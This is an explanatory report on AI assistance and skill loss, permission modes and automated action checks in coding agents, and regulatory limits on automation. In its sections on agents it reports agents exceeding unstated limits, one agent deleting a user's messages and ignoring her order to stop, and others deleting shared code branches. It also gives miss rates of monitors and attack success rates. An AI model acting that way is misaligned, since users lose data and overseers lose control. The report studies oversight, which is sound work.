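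Agent users knew that they understood their code less well but still preferred the agent. On a five-point scale, the chatbot group rated the option to switch between the two tools 4.1, the agent 3.9 and the chatbot 2.7. Balepur and colleagues did not let anyone switch, so it remains unknown whether students would switch at sensible moments.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* points out that experiments can measure learning only on a small scale, while records of AI use cover many people but don't show what they learn. Programming contests are a partial exception. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a practice and contest site, from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI in users' practice went with slower growth in skill among ordinary users, but not among those linked to the teams of two elite competitions. Competitions that ban AI may select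 people who use it to support their practice and exclude those who use it to replace practice. If so, studying only successful programmers would make AI look safer for learning than it is.

### Logic puzzles with more or less informative help

Two experiments from the University of California, Irvine, used puzzles to study this choice. In each puzzle, people used clues to put six objects in order. They first worked without AI for about eight minutes, then had 20 minutes in which some of them could ask for help, and finally worked without AI again. The "AI" was a simulation that revealed the positions of randomly selected objects and was always right.

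Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, varied how much each request for help revealed. Of 132 people, 42 had no help, 47 could reveal one object per puzzle, and 43 could reveal three. A solved puzzle earned one point, minus 0.2 points for a request.

Nearly everyone improved between the first and last phases, so the useful comparison is how much each group improved. The group that could reveal three objects did better than the no-AI group while it had help and, on average, no worse afterwards. The group that could reveal only one gained nothing while it had help and did somewhat worse afterwards, though this difference was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.08). Wu and colleagues think that revealing a single position interrupted people's reasoning without making the puzzle much easier. A smaller hint is therefore not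 always better for learning. But these positions were chosen at random, and a teacher would give a better hint by choosing one that helped with the next step.

More informative help may also have widened the gap between strong and weak solvers. When the AI offered three objects, people who started out weaker asked for help on 37% of puzzles, compared with 22% for stronger people, and they asked sooner. The final gap between the two groups was wider than among people without AI. Yet the weaker solvers were slightly more likely than the stronger ones to believe they had found a strategy.

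Wu and colleagues also compared people who had asked for help with matched participants who had not asked but had performed similarly in the first phase. Heavy users, who asked for help on more than 40% of puzzles, later took 116 seconds per puzzle and placed 4.2 objects correctly, while their matches took 78 seconds and placed 5.0. Light users did about as well as their matches.

Matching people on their first scores removes differences in measured skill but not in determination. Thirty of the 90 people who could have asked for help never did, and they were among the possible matches. People who turn down help may be unusually keen to solve problems themselves, as seemed likely in the fraction experiment by Liu, Christian and colleagues. Comparing heavy users with such people would make the heavy users look worse.

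### Putting a price on help

The second experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, partly avoids this problem by randomly assigning the price of a request. Each request revealed one object.

| | No AI | Dear help (0.18 points) | Cheap help (0.1 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 42 | 39 | 43 |
| Average number of requests | – | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| Gain in correct objects per minute | 1.95 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
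| Seconds per puzzle after help ended | 92 | 87 | 112 |

People did not choose the price they paid for help, so self-selection can't explain differences between these groups. People improved less when help was cheaper, but neither the difference in requests nor the difference in improvement is significant at the usual 5% level. The clearest result is that people who had received cheap help were slower afterwards, though about as accurate as the others. The experiment used only one-object help, the kind that had done worse in the earlier experiment.

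The researchers then used a statistical model to separate what people could do at the start from what they learned. Suppose two people both place five objects correctly in the last phase, but one began at three and the other at five. Their final scores are the same, yet only the first has improved. Scores also vary by luck, so the model treats accuracy and speed as imperfect signs of an underlying ability. In simplified form:

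later ability = initial ability + change

change = *a* + *b* × initial ability + *c* × solo share + unexplained variation

Solo share is the fraction of time on each puzzle that a person worked before asking for help, averaged over the middle phase. The second line allows people who start lower to improve by a different amount, and *c* shows whether people who worked alone for longer tended to learn more than others with the same initial ability.

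The estimate of *c* was 0.125, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.246, so the link between solo share and later performance is probably real but could be very small. One more minute of independent work out of 20 was associated with 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers later. When the researchers replaced solo share with the number of requests, they found no link. Asking for help may do little harm if the person thinks for a minute first, but asking at once skips that practice.

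The researchers call this an association because people chose how long to work alone. The model adjusts for initial ability but not for patience or interest, which could lead someone to both work alone longer and learn more.

The two experiments may also be less independent than they seem. They had different help conditions, and the researchers report recruiting 160 people for one and 150 for the other. But both had 42 people without AI, and the researchers don't say whether these were the same people. If they were, and that group performed unusually well or badly, both results would have been affected.

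### Giving up once the AI has gone

Working with AI may also make people less willing to try. Liu and colleagues tested this in their fraction experiment and two others with much the same design, which together recruited 1,222 people. Participants could skip any problem, and because wrong answers carried no penalty, the researchers treated skipping as giving up.

| Final problems, AI group and group without AI | Solved | Skipped |
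|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% and 74% | 20% and 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% and 77% | 10% and 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% and 89% | 8% and 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but someone who was bad at fractions could meet this cutoff by copying the AI's answers. They kept 97% of the AI group and only 74% of the other group, which therefore lost more of its weakest members. The second experiment screened people with a test they took before anyone had AI, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6.

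All the differences in the table are significant except the skipping rates in the second experiment, so the evidence that people solve fewer problems is stronger than the evidence that they give up more. Even if people would have solved every extra problem they skipped, skipping would explain only about half of the drop in problems solved in each experiment, and the rest came from wrong answers.

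In the second experiment, people who had mainly asked for answers skipped 13% of the final problems, compared with 5% of those who had asked for hints. All the groups had skipped at similar rates beforehand, which makes self-selection a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because skipping on three easy problems may not predict who will give up on harder ones. The participants received a fixed payment, and people with more reason to care about the result might persist longer.

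### Tasks in which help left no mark

Karny, Mayer and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with AI Assistance*, found that AI suggestions caused neither lasting harm nor lasting benefit to skill. In their game, 189 people steered a square to catch moving circles worth different numbers of points. Some of them had a planning program that continuously showed where to click next. People who had these suggestions throughout scored about 10% better than people who never had them. Those who had them only for the first eight minutes did worse when the suggestions stopped, but still about as well as people who had practised alone for the same time.

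Karny and colleagues suggest that the game depends on quick perceptual judgements, so players have little thinking to hand over. They expect more over-reliance in tasks that need strategy. The suggestions also appeared automatically, so the experiment can't show what happens when people choose how much help to request.

Results from Othello, a strategy board game, don't fit this explanation well. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Siyan, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), 111 people could consult an AI coach during one endgame puzzle, then attempted two more without it. The coach would reveal the best move on request. On the later puzzles, these players finished with an average of 0.25 more discs, out of 64, than 100 people who had never had the coach. The 95% interval ran from 0.58 fewer to 1.09 more, so any average harm was probably small.

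As usual, the average combines two different patterns. Players who explained their thinking to the coach did better later, while players who asked for the next move did better with the coach and worse without it. One player, who wrote only "where?!" and then "now?" four times, narrowly won the assisted game with 33 discs and then averaged 24 alone. Another asked about general principles and lost the assisted game with 19 discs, but later averaged 36, tied for the best result. That player complained that the coach was not helpful, so satisfaction can be a poor guide to which help is worth having.

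Siyan and colleagues stress that players who think aloud may be the ones who would have studied the board anyway. Adjusting for skill measured beforehand made no difference, but those measures hardly predicted later results even among people without AI, so the adjustment could not have removed much of any such bias. They call for an experiment that randomly assigns some people to think aloud.

How much people would have learned without help, and whether the help replaces the part that teaches them, may explain these results better than strategy does. In the second logic-puzzle experiment, people who never asked for help nearly doubled their speed, so help could displace a lot of learning. A single Othello puzzle may teach a beginner very little, with or without a coach. In the game with moving circles, people did improve with practice, but even with suggestions they had to steer and time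 every catch, much like players with aiming assistance. The Trio library was new to the programmers, so they had a lot to learn, and the assistant spared them many of the errors from which those without it seem to have learned.

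## Permission settings in coding agents

A coding agent can delete files, install software and send data over the internet, so its user has to decide what it may do as well as how much work to give it. The permission mode sets which actions the agent may take without asking. If it asks about every action, users face so many requests that many stop reading them. In August 2026, Anthropic began changing the default in its agent, Claude Code, so that a second AI model checks actions in place of the user. This check catches far more of the obviously dangerous commands than people do, but it often lets through actions that break a limit the user never stated.

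### What each mode allows

Claude Code works in a loop. The AI model chooses an action (such as reading a file or running a command), the program carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next one. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, found that a prompt set off around ten actions on average and sometimes more than 100.

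The program, not the model, enforces the permissions. Anthropic explains in its documentation that instructions in a prompt influence what the model tries to do but don't change what the program allows. The modes in the table come from Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

| Mode | What the agent can do without asking |
|---|---|
| Manual | Read files |
| Accept edits | Read files, edit them, and run common file commands in the project folder |
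| Plan | Read and explore, but not edit until the user approves a plan |
| Auto | Most things, subject to an automated check |
| Don't ask | Only what the user allowed in advance; the program refuses the rest |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything, with no check |

Users can switch between most modes with a keystroke, which makes these permission settings a form of adaptable automation. They can also write rules that always allow, always require approval for or always block particular commands. Blocking rules apply in every mode.

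In plan mode, the agent studies the code and proposes a plan, but it normally cannot edit anything. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the user can then approve the plan and continue in auto mode, approve it and review each edit, or send the agent back to planning.

Anthropic recommends bypass mode only on isolated systems where the agent can't damage anything important. Users have to accept responsibility the first time they start it. Even in bypass mode, the program normally asks before running a command that would delete something like the user's whole home folder. Users can use a setting whose name includes "EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY" to turn off this check.

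### How the automated check decides

In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit most of the project without a check, because the user can review and undo the edits later. A second model checks most other actions, including operating system commands and web requests. By default, it blocks actions such as mass-deleting stored data, changing live systems, and sending private data to outsiders.

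Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the check receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to argue for an action's approval. A quick first stage tends to block uncertain actions, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first would block.

| | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions wrongly blocked (10,000 actions by Anthropic staff) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
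| Real actions beyond the user's wishes that the check missed (52 actions) | 6.6% | 17% |

The second stage prevents many false alarms but lets more unwanted actions through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but misclassified the action as authorised by the user. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change doesn't authorise overwriting the project's shared history.

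When the check blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission, so auto mode is, to that extent, also adaptive automation.

### How Codex differs

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies more on a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections that the agent's commands can reach. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes one setting for these limits and another for when Codex must ask before crossing them.

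| Codex setting | What happens | Closest Claude Code mode |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Codex inspects files and asks before editing them or running commands | Manual |
| Workspace-write with approval on request (the default for local work) | Codex edits the project and runs routine commands, and asks before going beyond the sandbox | Accept edits |
| The same limits with Auto-review | A separate reviewer agent answers those requests | Auto |
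| Full access | Codex works without a sandbox or approval requests | Bypass permissions |

The default sandbox also blocks network access, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. OpenAI describes turning on Auto-review as a change of reviewer that doesn't widen the sandbox. Claude Code also has a sandbox, but auto mode doesn't require it.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions by agents at OpenAI. The sandbox could contain 9,280 of them, which needed no approval. Manual approval would have interrupted the user for each of the other 720. The reviewer agent instead approved 713 of these and refused seven. After the refusals, Codex found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

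The sandbox therefore removed about 93% of the possible requests without assessing anyone's intentions. This kind of limit is easier to predict than an AI model's judgement, but it doesn't protect against bad edits inside the project, which auto-review doesn't check either.

### How experience changes the setting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used Claude Code when manual approval was still the default.

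| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupted the agent | About 5% | About 9% |

A turn lasts from the user's prompt until the agent stops. The first row compares new users, with fewer than 50 sessions, to people with around 750. For interruptions, the new users had completed about ten sessions.

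Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners approve each action and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is more encouraging than studies of partly automated cars, which found that many drivers paid less attention over time.

But these figures are averages, so the experienced users who stopped approving actions may not be the ones who interrupted more. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, and people who dislike giving an agent so much freedom may stop using it before they reach 750 sessions.

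Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than checking safety. The most common reason for interrupting, in 32% of cases, was to correct the agent or give it missing technical information. In another 17%, users interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users wanted to take the next step themselves. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. But half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, so many may give users little reason to interrupt.

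*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that the freedom they gave their agents varied much more between developers than between activities. The operators in the simulated spacecraft cabin similarly had favourite levels of automation and rarely changed them. A developer who trusts an agent to write tests may therefore trust it to change a live system, where a mistake would matter more.

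### Approval fatigue

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by August 2026 users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but rejecting 39% of the plans it presented. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

Many people had also weakened manual mode without leaving it. In June, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some operating-system commands run without asking. Some of these rules allowed every command. Others allowed any program in a language such as Python, and these programs can do almost everything the commands can.

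People can review requests carefully and still have a high approval rate. If only one request in 100 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99%. OpenAI's reviewer agent approved 99.1% of real requests but refused 90.3% of the artificial test cases in which an agent went too far.

The difference between plans and single actions is also hard to interpret. Anthropic suggests that users examine plans more closely, which is plausible because plans describe the work in ordinary language and appear less often. But users can also reject a plan just because they want a different design, while most single commands contain nothing to object to.

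Developers' accounts suggest that they pay little attention to many permission requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster".

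In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Code review can miss harmful actions because a command can delete data or expose a password without changing the code.

Developers who knew of security incidents or risky practices approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and delegate more, so the correlation doesn't show that awareness makes people careless. It still suggests that warnings alone won't get developers to review actions closely.

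### The test with 1,053 paid testers

To measure how well people review permission requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in an environment made for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the displayed text of one ordinary permission request, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the request did no damage.

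The researchers gave the same commands to the automated check. Anthropic reports the totals and the number of times only one reviewer caught the command. The other figures are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

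The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the check caught 89%. If a person had also reviewed every command that the check allowed, together they would have caught 943 dangerous commands, only six more than the check alone. The gain would have been small because the testers rejected only about 5% of the dangerous commands that the check missed, compared with about 15% of those it blocked.

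People rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the check's results stayed the same. This is consistent with approval fatigue, but people who click through requests quickly may reach the fiftieth sooner, so fatigue may not explain the whole decline.

If attention does fall in this way, asking for approval more often can make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion with a model of reviewers who tire, not an experiment on people. Suppose, for example, that one agent asks about every action, and its tired user catches 5% of the dangerous ones. Another agent asks only about the riskiest tenth of its actions, which include 70% of the dangerous ones. If its more alert user catches 17% of those, they catch about 12% of all dangerous actions, more than twice as many as the first user, with a tenth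 of the requests.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the participants were probably less careful than they would be at work, because they weren't working on their own code and had nothing of their own to lose. Even so, the gap is large enough that an average user would be unlikely to match the check on obviously dangerous commands.

Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the result doesn't show how much detection varies between people. If everyone notices such commands about 14% of the time, almost nobody should rely on manual review. But if a careful 14% catch nearly all of them and the rest catch none, the careful users might have good reason to keep manual mode. Testing each person on several commands would help distinguish these possibilities.

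The experiment also does not show how many safe commands the check would have stopped. The low rate of false blocks among Anthropic's staff is reassuring, but it comes from a different test and an earlier version.

### When people review more carefully

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an independent experiment in which people did much better. The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

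| How participants supervised the agent | Unrequested actions blocked | Requests to the participant |
|---|---|---|
| They approved every action | 59.6% | 18 |
| An AI model approved some actions and referred the rest to them | 53.9% | 10 |
| They set rules in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 on average |

People in Yan's study who had to review every action blocked unwanted actions at over four times the rate at which Anthropic's testers blocked dangerous commands. Yan's participants had only 18 requests to answer, written in plain language, and more than a third were for things the user hadn't wanted, whereas each tester had to spot a single dangerous command among many routine ones. Neither group had anything real to lose, so the lack of consequences can't fully explain why the testers did so badly.

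The AI model in Yan's experiment referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. If it had blocked every action it referred, it would have stopped all seven, along with three actions that the user needed. Auto mode does better than manual approval in Anthropic's test partly because it blocks dangerous actions instead of leaving the decision to a tired person.

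Setting rules in advance gave the weakest protection. Participants could choose to allow, refuse or be asked about each of four kinds of action, including spending money and deleting things. They chose to be asked in 114 of 140 cases, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Choosing to be asked may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment didn't test this. Yan also added participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment, which makes the comparison less reliable than it looks.

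### From an option to the default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the automated check as an option developers had to turn on. From August 14, 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other apps on these plans. By late November, it was the starting mode on every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, for users with a recent version.

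People who had already chosen another default could keep it, though some were asked once whether to switch. Anyone who had made bypass mode their default could therefore continue without a check. The change mainly affected people who had never adjusted the setting and so had been approving actions by hand.

This fits poorly with Anthropic's earlier advice. In explaining how it built auto mode, Anthropic said the mode was meant for people who would otherwise bypass permissions, and for tasks where manual approval wasn't worth the effort. It called the mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. The later figures suggest that few people review that carefully, which is a reasonable argument for changing the default, but not for moving careful reviewers to auto mode.

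Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded each session for harm. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged 10 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 of every 1,000 auto sessions, the percentages would work out to 0.63 harmful sessions per 1,000 with manual approval and 0.72 in auto mode, making auto mode slightly worse. The comparison is weak evidence that the check prevents harm. Randomly assigning the default to new users would have been a much better test.

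### What administrators can lock

Employers can limit which permission settings their staff can choose. In Claude Code, administrators can set the starting mode for a whole organisation, remove auto mode, disable bypass mode and block particular commands. Garner Health, a US company, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. In organisations that use Anthropic's settings for confidential health data, sessions start in manual mode unless someone chooses another.

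In Claude Code, settings stored inside a project can make sessions start in a stricter mode, but they can't turn on auto or bypass mode. Otherwise, someone could publish a project that removed the permission checks for anyone who opened it.

Codex has similar controls. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how the company requires its own staff to keep Codex inside the sandbox. Codex can reach expected websites but not unwanted ones, and it needs approval before contacting unfamiliar ones. Staff can still choose how to work, but they can't give the agent full access.

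### Limits that the check doesn't know

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) independently tested the automated checks in Claude Code, Codex and a similar agent, Qwen Code. The agents carried out 128 routine tasks, such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up old files. Some requests didn't say exactly what the agent could touch, such as a request to delete old experiment files that didn't mention that other people's files were off limits.

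The researchers recorded which actions exceeded the limits in the answer key and whether the check approved them. They then reran the checks on the same actions, first with the original request and then with the limits spelled out.

| Actions beyond the limits that the check approved | Claude Code | Codex | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the tasks | 54% | 93% | 80% |
| On a second check of the same actions | 67% | 92% | 80% |
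| With the limits spelled out | 8% | 20–26% | 20% |

Spelling out the limits also reduced false alarms. The share of permitted actions that the checks blocked fell from 42% to 2% for Claude Code, from 10% to 3% for Codex and from 29% to 2% for Qwen Code. More capable models didn't consistently help when the limits were missing.

These results are consistent with the 89% from Anthropic's test. Its testers saw commands that were clearly dangerous, whereas deleting a colleague's old files looks much like deleting one's own. Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke a limit that appeared in neither the request nor anything the agent had read. A reviewer would have had to ask the user about those limits or guess them.

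The Claude Code sample had only 24 such actions, of which the product's check approved 13 the first time and 16 the second. Each product also judged its own agent's actions, so the table isn't a fair ranking of the checks. Yang and colleagues didn't test human reviewers. A user would know her own unstated limits but would still have to notice whose files were on the list.

When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits spelled out, none tried to exceed them in 384 attempts. Stating the limits in a sentence may therefore prevent more mistakes than improving the check. But the researchers took the limits from the answer key, and a busy user may not think of a limit until the agent has crossed it.

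The checks do better against deliberate attacks. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent succeeded against any of the three Claude models tested in auto mode. Against Codex with Auto-review, 5.8% succeeded. Auto mode probably contributed little to Claude's result, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models even in bypass mode. In tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the check initially missed 12% of artificial attacks and still missed 7% after Anthropic improved it.

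### Lost files and deleted messages

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, often called YOLO mode (short for "you only live once"). In 31, the agent had asked for approval without making clear what it was about to do. For example, a request to run a program called "setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what the program does. People who never had a problem don't file such reports, so the figures can't show how risky each mode is.

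Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. The software evidently let the agent delete messages without her approval, so confirmation depended on the model following her instruction. A confirmation rule enforced by the software would have been safer.

At Anthropic, one agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches, or parallel versions of the code, from a shared server. Another tried to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic says auto mode has since stopped an agent from shutting down processes across roughly 2,000 groups of running programs and deleting jobs that were training AI models. These cases show the danger is real, but the company chose them, so they can't show how often the check succeeds or fails.

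### What is left for the user

In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, users still made about 70% of planning decisions, such as what to build, and about 20% of decisions about how to carry out the plan. Plan review is therefore a natural point for oversight, because it comes before any damage, takes one decision instead of dozens, and lets the user set limits such as "only my own files".

Users still need to understand the work to review it well. Sessions in which the user seemed to be a novice at the task ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for intermediate to expert users. Programmers who delegate too much may also fail to learn what they need to judge a plan. Even a sound plan can go wrong, because neither the user nor the agent knows in advance what every command will do.

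Users can still stop an action after the agent has started it, but only if they are watching and the action takes long enough to interrupt. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents, and 52.3% said they check the result at the end. Checking at the end works for code that the user can restore, but it is too late to prevent harm such as a leaked password.

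Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and that it asked more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic described these pauses as an important kind of oversight. Auto mode encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions, which reduces interruptions but gives users fewer chances to state a limit they had left out.

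For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves. Users can stay in auto mode and add a rule that makes Claude Code ask before running particular commands, such as those that publish code. This need not bring back frequent approval requests, because Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its developer interface were irreversible. An AI model produced that estimate, which covers many kinds of work, so the share could be higher for people who run live systems.

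Many developers want this kind of protection. When Wu and colleagues asked what would make them give agents more freedom, more than half of the answers were clear limits, visible actions or mistakes that are easy to undo. Most developers said agents had reduced their workload, but many found supervising them mentally demanding. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission requests show whether the user can undo an action. They also recommend that programs not treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since someone who has approved 50 requests in a row may only be tired.

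## Rules that limit how far assistance may be turned up

An employer can stop its staff from switching a coding agent to the mode that gives it the most freedom. The European Union and the US state of Utah have made similar rules for AI that could affect people's health, jobs or rights, and researchers have proposed more general schemes. All these rules and proposals let someone other than the user set a ceiling on the level of assistance the user may choose. The case for a ceiling is strongest when mistakes would hurt other people, but whoever sets it needs evidence about which levels are safe.

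### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires developers of systems classed as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to ignore or reverse the output, decide not to use the system, and stop it safely.

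If an employer uses a high-risk system to rank job applicants, Article 14 requires that the recruiter be able to question and overrule the system, but it doesn't itself require the recruiter to approve every rejection. For most systems, then, it protects people's ability to reduce the assistance but sets no upper limit on it.

Under the EU AI Act, when a system identifies people at a distance by their faces or other physical features, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which are probably among the main uses of such systems.

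Article 14 also requires developers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes an uneven division of responsibility for this problem between developers and the organisations that use their systems. A developer can add a warning, but the employer decides how many cases each overseer must review per hour.

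Making overseers aware that an aid can fail may not help much. In the control-room experiment by Bahner and colleagues, participants who had seen the aid miss faults were less complacent about its alarms than those who had only been warned that it might fail. A stronger rule could require employers to plant errors among real cases and measure how many their overseers catch.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the EU adopted it in July 2026. The new dates come from *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin.

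| High-risk systems | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Certain uses in areas such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into products that EU safety law already covers | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, cites late technical standards and member states' slowness in setting up the bodies that check compliance. The regulation also narrows the definition of a safety component, which helps determine whether AI in a product counts as high-risk. AI meant only for user assistance, convenience or automation doesn't qualify. Because the developer determines what the AI is meant for, its description of the product can affect whether Article 14 applies. A coding agent used for ordinary programming would probably fall outside the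 rules in any case.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI prescribes treatments for mild to moderate acne. Patients give their medical history and upload photos of their face, and the AI chooses from a short list of creams and other topical treatments. Patients who have severe acne or need other kinds of medicine see a human clinician.

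The amount of human review falls in stages, which Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes.

| Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approve each prescription before the pharmacy receives it |
| Up to the 500th | Review each prescription after the AI has issued it |
| All later patients | Check a weekly sample |

KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the middle stage covers roughly the next 500 patients, so that stage would end closer to the 600th patient.

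Nolla can't loosen these limits alone. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires written consent from all parties, including the state's licensing division, for any change to the safety plan. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that regulates the industry must also take part in granting such an agreement.

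### Evidence for each step

The reported stages depend on the number of patients, not on how well the AI performs. Even a perfect record over the first 100 patients would leave a good deal of doubt. If the AI makes a serious mistake with a share *p* of patients, the chance of seeing none in *n* patients is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A run of 100 patients without a serious mistake would make an error rate as high as 3% unlikely, because at that rate such a run would occur only about 5% of the time. But at a 1% error rate, it would occur 37% of the time. About 500 patients without a serious mistake would be needed for similar confidence that the rate is below 0.6%.

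Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had also tested the AI on more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Those tests could be much stronger evidence, depending on how many cases the AI got wrong and whether they resembled real patients, who may take blurred photos or forget to mention an allergy.

The calculation also assumes that physicians notice every mistake, which is doubtful if they see the AI's recommendation first. In a better test, physicians would choose a treatment before seeing the AI's recommendation, at least for some patients, and another physician would then assess any disagreements.

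Moving from approval to later review also requires evidence that a delayed correction does little harm. Later review seems reasonable for most acne creams, because a physician who finds a mistake the next day can tell the patient to stop. It would be harder to justify for a drug whose first dose could be dangerous.

The move to weekly samples should depend on how patients fare. Acne treatments often take weeks to work, so if people sign up quickly, the 500th patient could arrive before anyone knows how the first few hundred have done. Nolla could supply this evidence, since it checks in with its patients weekly and sends the state monthly reports that include outcomes.

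The sample also has to be large enough to reveal a new problem. Suppose a software update raises the error rate to 2%. If physicians check 50 prescriptions a week, the first week's sample has a 64% chance of including at least one mistake, compared with 18% if they check ten. The state would also need a rule for returning to full review, since the reported stages only reduce it.

### An earlier pilot and its critics

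Utah had already tried staged review in January 2026, when it let an AI from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for 192 drugs. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians review the first 250 patients' renewals as they happen and the next 1,000 afterwards.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, so without their review about one renewal in 11 would have gone against a physician's judgement. Some of these disagreements may have been minor, the sample was small, and the physicians worked for Doctronic. The state has since begun an independent review.

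In April, Utah's Medical Licensing Board urged the state in a letter to suspend the pilot, Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state involved board members in planning the acne pilot.

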